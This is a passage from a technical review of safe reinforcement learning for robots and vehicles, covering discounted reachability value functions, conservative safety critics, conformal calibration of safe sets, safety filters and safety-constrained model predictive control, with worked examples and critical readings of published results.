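DeepReach needs the equations of motion. A reinforcement learning agent may have only recorded steps, so it has to learn from the one-step rule V = min{l, max V′}, where V′ is the value of the next state. This rule can get stuck on a wrong answer. If the estimate is −10 in every state and no real margin is that low, the right-hand side is also −10 everywhere, and further training changes nothing. Fisac and colleagues fixed this with a discount:

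V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over actions of V(s′) }

When every estimate starts at −10, this rule pulls each one toward l(s), and repeated updates converge to a single answer. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends immediately, and the current margin is then the worst one. The discounted value is too optimistic because the episode may end before the crash.

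The proof is short. Let V* be the true, undiscounted value, which never exceeds l. Start the discounted rule from any estimate U that is at least V* in every state, such as U = l. One update gives

(1 − γ) l + γ min{l, max U′} ≥ (1 − γ) V* + γ min{l, max V*′} = V*

because l ≥ V*, U′ ≥ V*′, and V* satisfies its own rule. The new estimate is again at least V*, and so is every later one, including the limit. The discounted margin is therefore never too low, and it is too high wherever the worst moment still lies ahead.

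Suppose a system is on an unavoidable path with margins of 1.0, then 0.5, then −0.5 forever.

| State | Present margin | True value | Value at γ = 0.6 | Value at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | −0.5 | +0.34 | −0.38 |
| Second | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.10 | −0.45 |
| Third and later | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

At γ = 0.6, the second state's value is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.10, and the first state's is 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × (−0.10) = +0.34. The first state looks safe although failure is certain. Its value is correctly negative for any γ above about 0.78, but states further from the failure need a larger γ. If the margin stays at 1.0 until it drops permanently to −0.5, a state k steps before the drop has the value 1 − 1.5γᵏ. This value is positive for states at least 8 steps before the drop at γ = 0.95, at least 41 steps at 0.99 and at least 406 steps at 0.999.

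One can instead discount only the future value. *Infinite Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2022) proves that its version of this rule finds the correct set for every γ below 1. Multiplying a future margin by a positive number never changes its sign, so the first state in the example scores −0.18 at γ = 0.6. But the result can be very small. At γ = 0.99, a margin of −0.5 that lies 400 steps ahead contributes only −0.009. When the task is only to avoid failure, every safe state scores exactly zero, so a slight error in a network can change the classification.

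Li, Lee and colleagues also describe the 2019 rule of Fisac and colleagues as learning a conservative approximation of the safe set, but the proof above shows the opposite for the rule's exact solution. Newer work addresses the problem in other ways. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026), El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues constructed another discounted rule that keeps the zero level in place, and their numerical results closely match Hamilton-Jacobi solutions. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes a method that lengthens a finite horizon step by step and so needs no discount.

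### Discounting when the agent must reach a goal

In a *reach-avoid* task, the agent has to reach a goal without failing on the way. Let g(s) be positive inside the goal and negative outside it. With signs converted, the rule that Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, derived is

V(s) = (1 − γ) min{l, g} + γ min{ l, max{g, max over actions of V(s′)} }

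In the reach-avoid rule, discounting errs toward caution because an episode that ends early counts as a failure unless the agent has already reached the target. The term min{l, g} is the lowest value the undiscounted V can take, so mixing it in cannot raise the result. The avoid-only rule instead mixes in l, the highest value V can take. Repeating the earlier proof with the inequalities reversed shows that the discounted reach-avoid value never exceeds the true one.

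If a robot has a clearance of 1 throughout and g is −1, −1 and then +1 as it arrives, the first state scores 2γ² − 1. At γ = 0.6 the score is −0.28, so the rule predicts failure for a robot that will succeed. At γ = 0.95 the score is 0.81. Hsu and colleagues prove that a larger γ never shrinks the predicted set, which always stays inside the true one. They state that the avoid-only rule lacks this guarantee.

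The guarantee applies to the exact solution, but the networks trained by Hsu and colleagues did not preserve it. The false-success rate, which counts states where the network predicted success but the learned policy failed, was 7% to 8% for a simulated car, 20% for a lunar lander and 23% for a game between two cars. Hsu and colleagues therefore simulate the learned policy before relying on the network's prediction. With an exact simulator, this removes all false successes. But in the two-car game, the simulation used a learned opponent. When they searched 59,049 alternative action sequences for that opponent, they found sequences that made the policy fail from 33% of the sampled states where the simulation had shown success.

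### Training toward a lower bound

DeepReach penalizes violations of its equation equally in both directions, so its errors can make the margin too high or too low. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) changes the training target so that errors should fall on the cautious side. It uses *subsolutions*, which are functions that start no higher than l and keep both terms of the equation at zero or less everywhere. A subsolution always lies at or below the true V.

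The network's form takes care of one term:

V = l − τ × softplus(network output)

The softplus function is always positive, so V can't exceed l, and V equals l when τ = 0. Training constrains the other term, the residual R = ∂V/∂τ − H. ConDR penalizes R only where it is above −ε, with ε usually set to 0.02. This penalty alone would allow the network to classify every state as unsafe. To prevent that, ConDR adds a second penalty equal to the smaller of |R + ε| and l − V, which is zero only where R = −ε or V = l. A third penalty, with a much lower weight, discourages residuals far below −ε.

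Let V_ε be the exact solution of this stricter problem. Givens and colleagues prove that

V_true − ετ ≤ V_ε ≤ V_true

The upper bound holds because V_ε is a subsolution of the original equation. For the lower bound, subtracting ετ from V_true lowers its time derivative by ε but leaves its slopes across states, and therefore H, unchanged. The resulting function meets the stricter condition. V_ε is the largest function that does, so it is at least V_true − ετ. With ε = 0.02 and a horizon of 1, the target is at most 0.02 below the true margin, compared with a collision distance of 0.25 for the aircraft in their tests.

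The margin ε also covers errors in the model of the dynamics. If the model's H is wrong by no more than ε and the residual under that model is at most −ε, the estimate is still a lower bound for the real system. When Givens and colleagues made the pursuing aircraft faster and the evading one slower than the model assumed, the number of collisions stayed about the same until the mismatch roughly equaled ε.

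None of this certifies the trained network, because it only approximates V_ε and training checks it only at sampled points. If its residual were at most δ everywhere, its estimate would exceed the true margin by at most δT, where T is the horizon. Raising the safety threshold from 0 to δT would then exclude every unsafe state. But checking a finite sample cannot establish that the residual is at most δ everywhere.

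Givens and colleagues tested ConDR on a two-aircraft collision game modeled with three or six state variables, a three-vehicle problem with nine, and a quadrotor with 13. In the collision tests, a filter based on each network could override a controller that otherwise steered straight ahead.

| Measure | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states classified as safe, 3 variables | | 0.22% | 0.09% |
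| Unsafe states classified as safe, 6 variables | | 1.23% | 0.06% |
| Safe states classified as unsafe, 3 variables | | 0.59% | 0.71% |
| Safe states classified as unsafe, 6 variables | | 0.32% | 0.65% |
| Collisions, 9 variables | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Collisions, 13 variables | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

ConDR intervened as often as DeepReach in the nine-variable problem. With the quadrotor it intervened on 1.4% of steps, compared with 0.6% for DeepReach.

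ConDR could have achieved this simply by adding a fixed margin. To test that, Givens and colleagues adjusted each network's threshold until it missed at most 1% of the unsafe states, then compared the sizes of the predicted unsafe sets. In the three-variable version, ConDR's set filled 8.82% of the state space and DeepReach's filled 9.00%, while the true set fills 8.63%. In the six-variable version of the same game, ConDR's set was slightly larger, at 7.63% against 7.60%. Givens and colleagues claim smaller sets at matched error rates in their abstract, but ConDR's set was smaller than DeepReach's only in the three-variable version. The two larger systems have no reference solution, so nobody can match the networks' error rates on them.

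ConDR had a clearer advantage in the filter experiments. In the three-variable game with a pursuer that always turned toward the evader, ConDR had no collisions when started from states known to be safe. DeepReach and a variant called MADR, which also learns from simulated plans, needed a threshold of at least 0.03 to avoid all collisions from these states, and they then intervened 60% to 80% more often than ConDR.

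A filter that misses few unsafe states can still fail to prevent collisions. In the six-variable game, ConDR misclassified only 0.06% of unsafe states, yet 7.8% of runs from verified safe states ended in a collision when the pursuer used a learned strategy. The filter takes its evasive action from the slope of V, and a network can get the sign of V right but the slope wrong. A version without the second penalty classified every state as unsafe, so it missed none, but 35% of runs with its filter ended in a collision, about twice the rate with no filter.

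### Correcting a trained safe set by sampling

Engineers can also measure a network's errors after training and move its threshold to compensate. *Conformal prediction* turns the errors on a random sample into a bound that holds for a chosen share of new cases from the same distribution. It assumes nothing about the shape of that distribution.

Givens and colleagues drew 200,000 random combinations of state and time and computed how far the network violated either condition at each. They sorted the violations from smallest to largest and took the one at rank 198,137 as δ. In a sample of this size, an average of 198,000 violations would fall below the true 99th percentile, with a standard deviation of about 44. The chosen rank is about three standard deviations higher, which gives 99.9% confidence that at least 99% of the sampled distribution has a violation no larger than δ.

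They then raised the threshold to δT. For the quadrotor, δ was 0.158 for ConDR and 0.231 for DeepReach, and the corrected unsafe sets filled 7.1% and 12.4% of the state space. Part of the difference in size arises because DeepReach can also violate V ≤ l, so its threshold has to rise by δ(T + 1), which is twice δT when T = 1.

The 1% of cases outside the bound matter because the threshold formula requires δ to hold everywhere. In the three-variable game, 1% of the state space is more than a tenth the size of the true unsafe set. Givens and colleagues therefore treat the corrected set as an estimate, not a formal certificate.

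Simulated runs allow a more direct check. Lin and Bansal's *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) applies conformal bounds to such runs. Suppose engineers simulate the safety controller from 1,000 random states in the predicted safe set and see no failures. If the controller failed from more than 0.7% of that set, the chance of seeing no failures would be below one in a thousand. If engineers see failures, they can raise the threshold and test again, but they need a fresh sample or an allowance for the number of thresholds tried.

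This guarantee covers random draws from the tested set, under the tested controller and simulator, but a task policy doesn't visit states at random. If the unsafe 0.7% all lies in a band near the boundary, and that band makes up 5% of the set, then 14% of the band is unsafe. A policy that repeatedly triggers its safety filter may spend much of its time there. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens after the simulated horizon ends.

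### Reward inside the safe set, recovery outside

An agent can also use a margin value to decide when to pursue reward at all. Inside the safe set, it should maximize reward using only actions that keep it there. Outside the set, some violation is unavoidable, so the agent should minimize the worst one. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced FISOR, which learns this division from a fixed dataset.

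FISOR uses the discounted margin rule, whose maximum over next actions could pick an unrecorded action with an overestimated margin. To avoid this, it uses *expectile regression*, which fits V to the margins of recorded actions but gives nine times as much weight to errors where an action's margin is above V. V then lies between the average and the highest of these margins. If half the recorded actions in a state have a margin of 1 and half have −1, V is 0.8. If only one in ten has a margin of 1 and the rest have −1, V is 0, and the state is on the edge of the predicted safe set. FISOR is therefore more cautious in states where few recorded actions are safe, which counteracts the discount's optimism.

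The policy then learns to imitate recorded actions, with weights that depend on whether the state is predicted to be safe. In states predicted to be safe, actions with a negative margin get zero weight, and those with high reward get more weight. In other states, actions with a high margin get more weight. To act, the policy draws 16 candidate actions and executes the one with the highest predicted margin.

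Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 tasks with limits of 5 or 10 on total cost. FISOR was the only one of seven methods to stay within the limit on every task. Its normalized reward was low on some tasks, with −0.02 on the easier button-pressing task and −0.04 on a task with a swimming robot.

Zheng and colleagues tested two parts of their method by ablation. Replacing the margin value with a cost value lowered average reward over eight tasks from 0.39 to −0.03 and raised average cost from 0.10 to 1.12 times the limit. A cost value is never negative and should be exactly zero in safe states, so small errors make those states look unsafe. Removing the recovery objective raised cost on one navigation task from 0.33 to 5.46 times the limit, because a policy trained only for safe states had not learned how to return to them. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation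 and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) builds on the same division between feasible and infeasible states.

Safe Score Matching, by Li and colleagues, applies the division to agents that collect their own data. Its policy is a *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps. It can represent separate groups of good actions. For example, a drone facing an obstacle may pass on the left or the right, but a policy that averages the two would fly into it. Training steers actions toward higher predicted reward where the predicted margin is at least zero, and toward a higher margin where it is negative.

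To estimate the best margin in a state, the method compares one action from the policy with several noisy copies of it. For a fixed critic, the best of these candidates cannot have a higher estimated margin than the best of all actions, which makes the division cautious. The critic can still be too optimistic. Li and colleagues prove that if its error never exceeds e, requiring a margin of e instead of zero keeps every unsafe state out of the reward branch. They did not establish such a bound, and their experiments used a threshold of zero.

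The comparison uses two speed-limit tasks with a cost limit of 25 and averages results over five runs. CAL and ALGD constrain expected cost, while RAC and RESPO also learn margin values.

| Method | Swimmer reward | Swimmer cost | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 31 | 27.9 | 2,631 | 28.3 |
| ALGD | 49 | 6.5 | 2,695 | 42.0 |
| RAC | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
| RESPO | 37 | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 |
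| Safe Score Matching | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |

RESPO trained for ten times as many steps as the others. RAC's average on HalfCheetah includes two runs that broke the speed limit at almost every step, so a margin value alone does not make a method reliable. Safe Score Matching had its highest costs in the first 100,000 of its one million training steps, before it had learned an accurate critic.

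Li and colleagues compared the critics' predictions with what happened when the policies ran in three flight-control tasks. On a quadrotor and a fixed-wing aircraft, Safe Score Matching's predictions that a state was safe were correct more often than any other method's. On a task that required flying close to the altitude limits, Safe Score Matching predicted the fewest states to be safe, and RESPO's predictions of safety were correct more often.

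### One value for reward and safety

The methods above keep separate values for reward and safety and switch between them. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, extended that approach to worst-case disturbances. Rao and colleagues instead learn a joint value in which the safety value limits how much reward counts. Leaving out the disturbance, their rule is

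Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{r, l} + γ min{ r + E[max Q(s′, a′)], Q_safe(s, a) }

Q_safe is the discounted margin value of the current policy, multiplied by a scale factor K. The agent learns both values together and takes the action with the highest Q.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so total discounted reward is at most 100. With K = 1,000, an action with a margin value of 0.2 has a cap of 200. This is above the highest possible total, so the agent can compare such actions by reward alone. An action with a margin value of −0.2 has a cap of −200, so the agent avoids it. With K = 100, the safe action's cap would be only 20, and the agent would give up reward to stay farther from danger than it needs to.

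Rao and colleagues prove that learning converges to the highest reward any safe policy can earn, under these main conditions:

- States, actions and disturbances are finite in number, and the agent stores its values in tables.
- The updates have no systematic error, and the estimates stay bounded.
- The safety value learns on a faster schedule than the joint value.
- The joint value comes close to a table that already separates actions that stay in the safe set from those that might leave it.
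- Near such tables, the safety value is clearly negative for every action that might leave the safe set.
- K is at least (2 − γ)R/((1 − γ)m), where R is the largest reward per step and m is the smallest safety value that the safe policies have anywhere in the safe set.

The condition on negative safety values rules out the error that discounting causes. In the earlier example with γ = 0.6, consider an action that leads from a state with a margin of 1.0 to the doomed first state. It would score 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.34 = 0.60, so the condition fails. A γ close to 1 makes the condition easier to satisfy but increases the required K.

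The condition on K is also hard to meet in robotics. For the numbers above and m = 0.2, K must be at least 505, and this minimum grows without limit as m approaches zero. With continuous states, the safe set normally includes its boundary, where the margin value is zero. For m = 0, Rao and colleagues show only that the lost reward approaches zero as K grows, provided that requiring a very small positive margin barely reduces the reward.

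A neural version, JointSAC, was tested in 11 simulated environments with an adversary disturbing the robot. Each result is the average of 1,500 test runs from five trained policies. The table shows reward, with cost in parentheses, for four of the environments.

| Environment | JointSAC | Safety filter | SAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0.00) | 755 (0.40) |
| Walker | 2,870 (0.00) | 973 (0.00) | 701 (0.27) |
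| HalfCheetah with speed limit (v1) | 2,238 (0.00) | 1,152 (0.00) | 1,687 (0.47) |
| Ant with speed limit (v0) | 941 (0.00) | 674 (0.05) | 1,252 (0.12) |

JointSAC's average cost did not exceed 0.03 in any environment, and it earned more reward than the safety filter in 10 of the 11. Both scored almost the maximum in the remaining environment, a pole-balancing task. Lagrangian methods earned more reward in a few environments, but with higher costs.

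The convergence theorem does not cover these neural networks. Rao and colleagues recommend setting K as high as practical, although a very large K can make training unstable. The method also needs a continuous margin function and full knowledge of the state, which are often hard to provide outside simulation.

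## How caution reduces reward, and how to reduce that loss

A critic that overestimates cost can reduce reward in four ways. The agent may reject safe actions. The Lagrange multiplier λ may keep rising because predicted cost stays above the limit. The cost estimates may become so flat that they no longer indicate which direction is safer. An agent that avoids a harmless state also collects no data there, so it never corrects its overestimate. These losses often occur together, but they have different remedies.

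### Rejecting safe actions

In the ten-action example, every action had a true cost of 30, and adding a margin of 10 to each cost estimate cut the chance of accepting at least one of them from 0.82 to 0.013. Now suppose one of the ten has a true cost of 21, which is below the limit of 25. The margin cuts this action's chance of passing from 0.79 to 0.12, because it now passes only if the critic underestimates its cost by at least 6. In 87% of such states no action passes, and the agent has to use its fallback.

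A larger margin trades one kind of mistake for the other, while a more accurate critic reduces both.

| Standard deviation of the critic's errors | Margin | Chance that the safe action passes | Chance that at least one of the nine dangerous actions passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.002 |

The loss is greatest where the most rewarding safe action lies close to the safety limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes a navigation task in which an obstacle always stands between the start and the goal, making the direct route unsafe. The best safe action lies exactly on the boundary of the set of safe actions, so any safety margin excludes it.

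### A multiplier that keeps rising

Suppose a policy has a true cost of 20, the limit is 25, and the critic adds 10 to every estimate. If the algorithm updates λ from the predicted cost of 30, λ rises until the true cost falls to 15. If the critic instead adds 30, the predicted cost exceeds the limit even for a robot that never moves, so λ rises for as long as training continues, and reward eventually has almost no influence on the policy.

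Updating λ from the measured cost of recent episodes avoids this problem, but λ can still overshoot. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that the standard update acts like integral control, which responds to the accumulated error. Suppose each update changes λ by 0.01 times the excess cost. If cost stays 10 above the limit for 50 updates, λ rises by 5. If cost then stays 5 below the limit, λ takes 100 updates to fall by the same amount, and the agent is too cautious in the meantime. Stooke and colleagues added terms that respond to the current excess and to how fast it is changing, which dampened the oscillations.

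### Estimates too flat to follow

Suppose three steering angles have true failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and an inflated critic predicts 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99. The order is right, but the difference between the safest and the most dangerous angle has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.03. The penalty weight λ would have to be about 17 times higher to restore the original difference in penalty, which would magnify the noise in the critic's estimates by the same factor. If all three estimates reach a cap of 1, the slope is zero and no value of λ helps.

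### Overestimates that persist

An agent stops choosing actions whose cost it overestimates, so it doesn't collect the data that would correct the estimate. It still tries actions whose cost it underestimates, and doing so corrects those errors. The errors that remain are therefore mostly overestimates, even if the critic's errors average zero at first. The agent that rejected the safe action above may go on rejecting it for the rest of training, much as WCSAC kept avoiding the long route in the maze that McCarthy and colleagues built. Caution about reward adds to the problem, and Li and colleagues designed COP-Q partly because two independent cautious estimates discourage useful exploration.

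The remedy is to explore deliberately within a limit on risk, as COX-Q does. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) measures how much exploration is worthwhile in SOOPER, an algorithm that combines pessimism about safety with a bonus for exploring. With a small bonus, the agent explored too little to enlarge the region it treated as safe. With a large one, it explored so much that it collected less reward during training. An intermediate bonus worked best, and its exact value mattered less the longer the agent trained.

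### When a bias is only a stricter limit

If a critic adds the same amount b to every estimate, then

Q + b ≤ d exactly when Q ≤ d − b

If the critic overestimates by b = 10 and the limit is d = 25, the agent accepts the same actions as an unbiased agent with a limit of 15. Multiplying every estimate by a constant k has the same effect as dividing the limit by k. The designer could therefore have changed the limit instead of the critic, and a much stricter limit can greatly reduce reward. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023), reducing the limit from the usual 25 to 0 made training unstable for the Lagrangian methods, which then failed to earn a reasonable reward.

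This equivalence applies where the algorithm compares an estimate with a limit. A Lagrangian agent that updates λ from measured cost makes no such comparison, and adding b to every estimate does not change which action scores highest. A constant bias therefore neither protects this agent nor reduces its reward.

An uneven bias in the critic's risk estimates can change which action looks safer, which adjusting the safety limit cannot do. If the agent knows action A well but has rarely tried action B, a critic that adds two standard deviations of its error to each estimate will usually add more to B's. B can then look riskier than A even when it is safer.

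| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | 22 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 1 | 8 |
| Estimate with a margin that follows the error | 24 | 36 |
| Estimate with a margin of 16 for both | 38 | 36 |

With a limit of 25, the uneven margin accepts A and rejects B. No limit on the original estimates could do this, because any limit that accepts A also accepts B. A uniform margin large enough to cover B's error rejects both.

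The benefit of a safety margin depends on how well it tracks the critic's error, and the loss of reward occurs where the critic is least accurate. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter that uses the highest estimate from several cost critics. Of the tasks tested, HalfCheetah had the largest prediction error, and the filter was also more conservative on that task.

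### The Uncertain Safety Critic

Bethell and colleagues built the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) to provide this kind of uneven bias. They argue that the conservative critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues inflates cost almost everywhere, which flattens the critic's slopes until the policy stops improving.

USC starts by giving each step in a training batch an uncertainty score. Let g be the row of numbers that shows how the predicted cost of that step would change if each of the network's weights changed slightly. The score is

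u = g (Σ gᵢᵀgᵢ + δI)⁻¹ gᵀ

where the sum runs over the batch, I is the identity matrix and δ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. The score is high when few other samples constrain the weights on which the prediction depends. For a critic that stores one number per state and action, it is about 1/n, where n is how often the pair occurs in the batch. A pair that occurs once scores about 1, and a pair that occurs four times scores about 0.25.

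The formula separates samples less well when the network is large. A batch has 64 samples, while the critic's middle layer alone has over 65,000 weights, so the 64 rows are normally independent of one another and every score is near 1 unless δ is large compared with the slopes. Bethell and colleagues nevertheless found that the critic's errors rose almost steadily with its estimated uncertainty, so their code may use an approximation that separates the samples better.

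The score then sets the weight of the conservative penalty:

ũ = log(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average

Scores of 1 and 0.25 give weights of 0.69 and 0.22, or 1.39 and 0.45 when doubled. The critic minimizes

½(Q_C(s, a) − target)² − ½ũ[log Σ exp z(s, a′) − z(s, a)]

Here z is the predicted cost in standard deviations from the batch average, a is the recorded action, and the sum covers actions a′ drawn at random. Minimizing this expression raises the predicted cost of random actions relative to the recorded one. Most of the increase goes to random actions whose predicted cost is already high. For example, with two random actions at z = 0 and z = 2, the second receives 88% of the increase.

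The formula printed in the paper has a plus sign before the penalty, which would lower the predicted cost of random actions, but the paper's text describes the cautious version given here. If the code followed the printed formula, the results would need a different explanation.

Bethell and colleagues draw the alternative actions uniformly, whereas Bharadhwaj and colleagues drew them from the current policy. Bethell and colleagues offer a proof that uniform sampling makes the penalty larger, since a policy that avoids danger rarely proposes dangerous actions. Their inequality subtracts the natural logarithm of the number of samples, which is 4.2 for 64 samples. It is therefore informative only when the predicted risk of the dangerous actions is more than 4.2 standard deviations above that of the least risky action.

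The last component, a *refinement step*, is meant to stop the critic from penalizing rarely visited regions forever. After each update, USC selects the most uncertain samples and finds nearby samples with confident predictions. It averages the neighbors' costs, giving closer neighbors more weight, and trains the critic toward that average. With one neighbor at distance 1 and a cost of 0, and another at distance 3 and a cost of 4, the new target is 1. Another penalty keeps the critic close to its previous predictions.

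Interpolation adds no new evidence about danger, so if an untried action lies inside a narrow hazard and all its known neighbors are safe, the refinement step lowers its predicted cost toward zero. In the experiments, though, adding refinement lowered the measured cost on all six tasks. It also cut reward on HalfCheetah from 6.64 to 3.76.

### What the reward and cost table shows

Bethell and colleagues ran each method five times on six simulated tasks. The table gives the average reward during training, with cost in parentheses. All the agents used the same basic algorithm, DDPG.

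| Task | Cost limit | No safety critic | Plain critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 6.57 (1.05) | 6.60 (1.02) | 6.56 (1.03) | 6.55 (0.96) |
| CarGoal2 | 5 | 8.74 (5.36) | 7.54 (5.65) | 8.65 (5.28) | 8.84 (5.05) |
| CarButton1 | 5 | 6.20 (9.50) | 5.12 (5.96) | 5.48 (5.57) | 6.38 (6.01) |
| CarButton2 | 5 | 7.51 (10.30) | 2.48 (4.04) | 6.45 (6.49) | 7.69 (6.32) |
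| FetchReach (robot arm) | 5 | −4.36 (8.19) | 1.98 (3.18) | −1.53 (3.91) | 3.92 (3.20) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 5.71 (21.82) | 3.19 (0.32) | 4.13 (2.71) | 3.76 (0.20) |

USC earned the most reward on four of the six tasks. It exceeded the cost limit on both CarButton tasks, on HalfCheetah and, very slightly, on CarGoal2. Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer safety violations, but that figure matches the comparison with the agent that has no safety critic. Compared with the conservative critic, USC's cost was 8% higher on CarButton1 and 3% lower on CarButton2.

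Despite its name, the conservative critic had a higher cost than the plain critic on CarButton2, FetchReach and HalfCheetah, and more reward on CarButton2 and HalfCheetah. On CarButton2, the plain critic's agent stalled, not the conservative critic's. These results are therefore weak evidence that conservative critics sacrifice reward for safety.

Tests after training are less favorable to USC on safety and more favorable on task completion. USC succeeded in all ten test runs on each task. The agent with the conservative critic succeeded in 70% of runs on CarButton1 and 80% on CarButton2, compared with 50% and 0% for the agent with the plain critic. But USC's average cost was above the limit of 5 on CarGoal2 (20.2), CarButton1 (15.9) and CarButton2 (13.6). Costs varied greatly between runs, so these averages are imprecise.

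The more direct test of the flattening argument compares the slopes of each critic's cost map with those of the true map. On CarGoal2, the only task where Bethell and colleagues measured this, the mean squared error was 0.10 for USC, 0.58 for the plain critic and 1.95 for the conservative critic, so the conservative critic flattened or distorted the slopes most. Yet its agent earned a reward of 8.65, nearly as much as USC's 8.84 and well above the plain critic's 7.54. Accurate slopes may help, but they do not explain how the three methods rank by reward on this task.

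USC also took longer to train, with 20 hours per run on CarGoal2 compared with 10 for the other methods.

### A filter that weakens with uncertainty

A safety filter can lose reward by correcting too many actions or by correcting them too strongly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) uses uncertainty to adjust both the number and the strength of corrections. Its critic predicts the probability that a four-legged robot will avoid failure for the next H steps. The filter averages the lowest 40% of predictions from five such critics, so it intervenes earlier when they disagree. If the five predict 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the filter uses 0.50 instead of their mean, 0.72.

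Once it intervenes, disagreement makes the correction smaller. For an action that consists of a single number, the correction is

D × a/(a² + σ²/1,000)

where D is the shortfall in predicted safety, a is the slope of predicted safety with respect to the action, and σ is the standard deviation across the critics. Take D = 0.1 and σ = 0.3. With a slope of 0.5, the correction is 0.2 whether or not the formula includes σ. With a slope of 0.01, the correction is 10 without σ and 5.3 with it. The uncertainty term thus matters mainly where the critics are nearly flat, and where the filter would otherwise make a huge correction on very little information.

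Ju and colleagues also train the policy to propose actions close to the filtered ones, so the filter has less to correct. In simulation, they tested the robot on flat and uneven ground with random errors in its actions and sudden pushes. Their method had the highest success rates overall, compared with a controller without a filter and one whose filter looked only one step ahead.

Looking further ahead can make a safety critic worse. A one-step critic missed failures that took longer to develop. A 50-step horizon is harder to learn, and the resulting critic was often too cautious in unfamiliar conditions, which lowered returns and sometimes success rates. The best compromise was 25 steps, or half a second.

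Ju and colleagues compared their critic with SafeFall, an earlier method for predicting falls, while the robot was being pushed around.

| | New critic, flat | SafeFall, flat | New critic, uneven | SafeFall, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures missed | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes flagged as unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Steps of warning before failure | 30.0 | 12.1 | 24.8 | 16.8 |

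The new critic warned of failures earlier and missed fewer of them, but it also raised more than four times as many false alarms. The same comparison lists an overall accuracy of only about 55% to 62% for both predictors, which is inconsistent with these low error rates, so the exact percentages are doubtful.

An inaccurate model of the robot can also cause false alarms. In one run on uneven ground, a version of the filter that relied on a simulator to predict the next state predicted that the safety value would drop to about 0.5. The critic's value for the actual next state stayed close to 1, so the filter had corrected the action unnecessarily. Ju and colleagues preferred a critic that takes the action as an input and doesn't need a prediction of the next state.

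### Planning with the safety value

A filter often intervenes too late to find a good alternative. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead include the safety value in planning in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*. *Model predictive control* plans a short sequence of actions, executes the first, and plans again from the new state. An ordinary planner checks for collisions only within its planning horizon. Wang and colleagues also require the last planned state to have a margin value of at least zero.

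Suppose the braking car from earlier is traveling at 20 meters per second, is now 45 meters from the wall, and plans one second ahead. A plan to keep its speed ends 25 meters from the wall without a collision, so the ordinary planner accepts it. But the car needs 40 meters to stop at that speed, so the margin value at the end of the plan is negative and the new constraint rejects the plan.

If the margin value is exact and the system starts in the safe set, the planner always has a valid plan. After taking the first action of a plan, it can keep the rest and add one more action that stays in the safe set, though it may find a better plan.

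Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm with weakened motors that had to move a heavy object around an obstacle. The table shows the share of 100 runs that had no collision. The filter used the same learned margin value as the new planner.

| Planning horizon (steps) | Ordinary planning | Ordinary planning with a filter | Planning with the safety value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 80% | 80% |
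| 8 | 70% | 83% | 81% |
| 10 | 81% | 88% | 84% |
| 12 | 83% | 90% | 84% |
| 15 | 84% | 82% | 88% |

The filter was safer at three of the five horizons, so the simulation does not show that planning with the safety value is generally safer. Planning with the safety value brought the arm closer to its goal on average than the filter did at every horizon except the longest. But these averages exclude runs with collisions, so they cover different runs for each method.

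The optimizer caused most of the remaining failures. In 72 of the 83 failed runs with the new planner, it could not satisfy the safety constraint before the collision, even though the arm was still in the predicted safe set. Wang and colleagues required a margin value of 0.05 instead of zero to allow for errors. Extra caution can reduce safety as well as reward, since a larger buffer, they warn, can make the problem harder to solve and the solver unstable.

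On a real arm with a virtual obstacle, the new planner avoided collisions in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 4 for the filter and 3 for ordinary planning. If the planner and the filter were equally safe, a gap at least this large between them would still occur about 17% of the time.

Some of the planner's caution is unnecessary for a task that ends. The margin value that Wang and colleagues used measures whether the arm can stay safe forever, but the simulated task lasted 15 seconds. They suggest using the value for the remaining time instead, which is never lower and so permits more plans.

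### Comparing methods fairly

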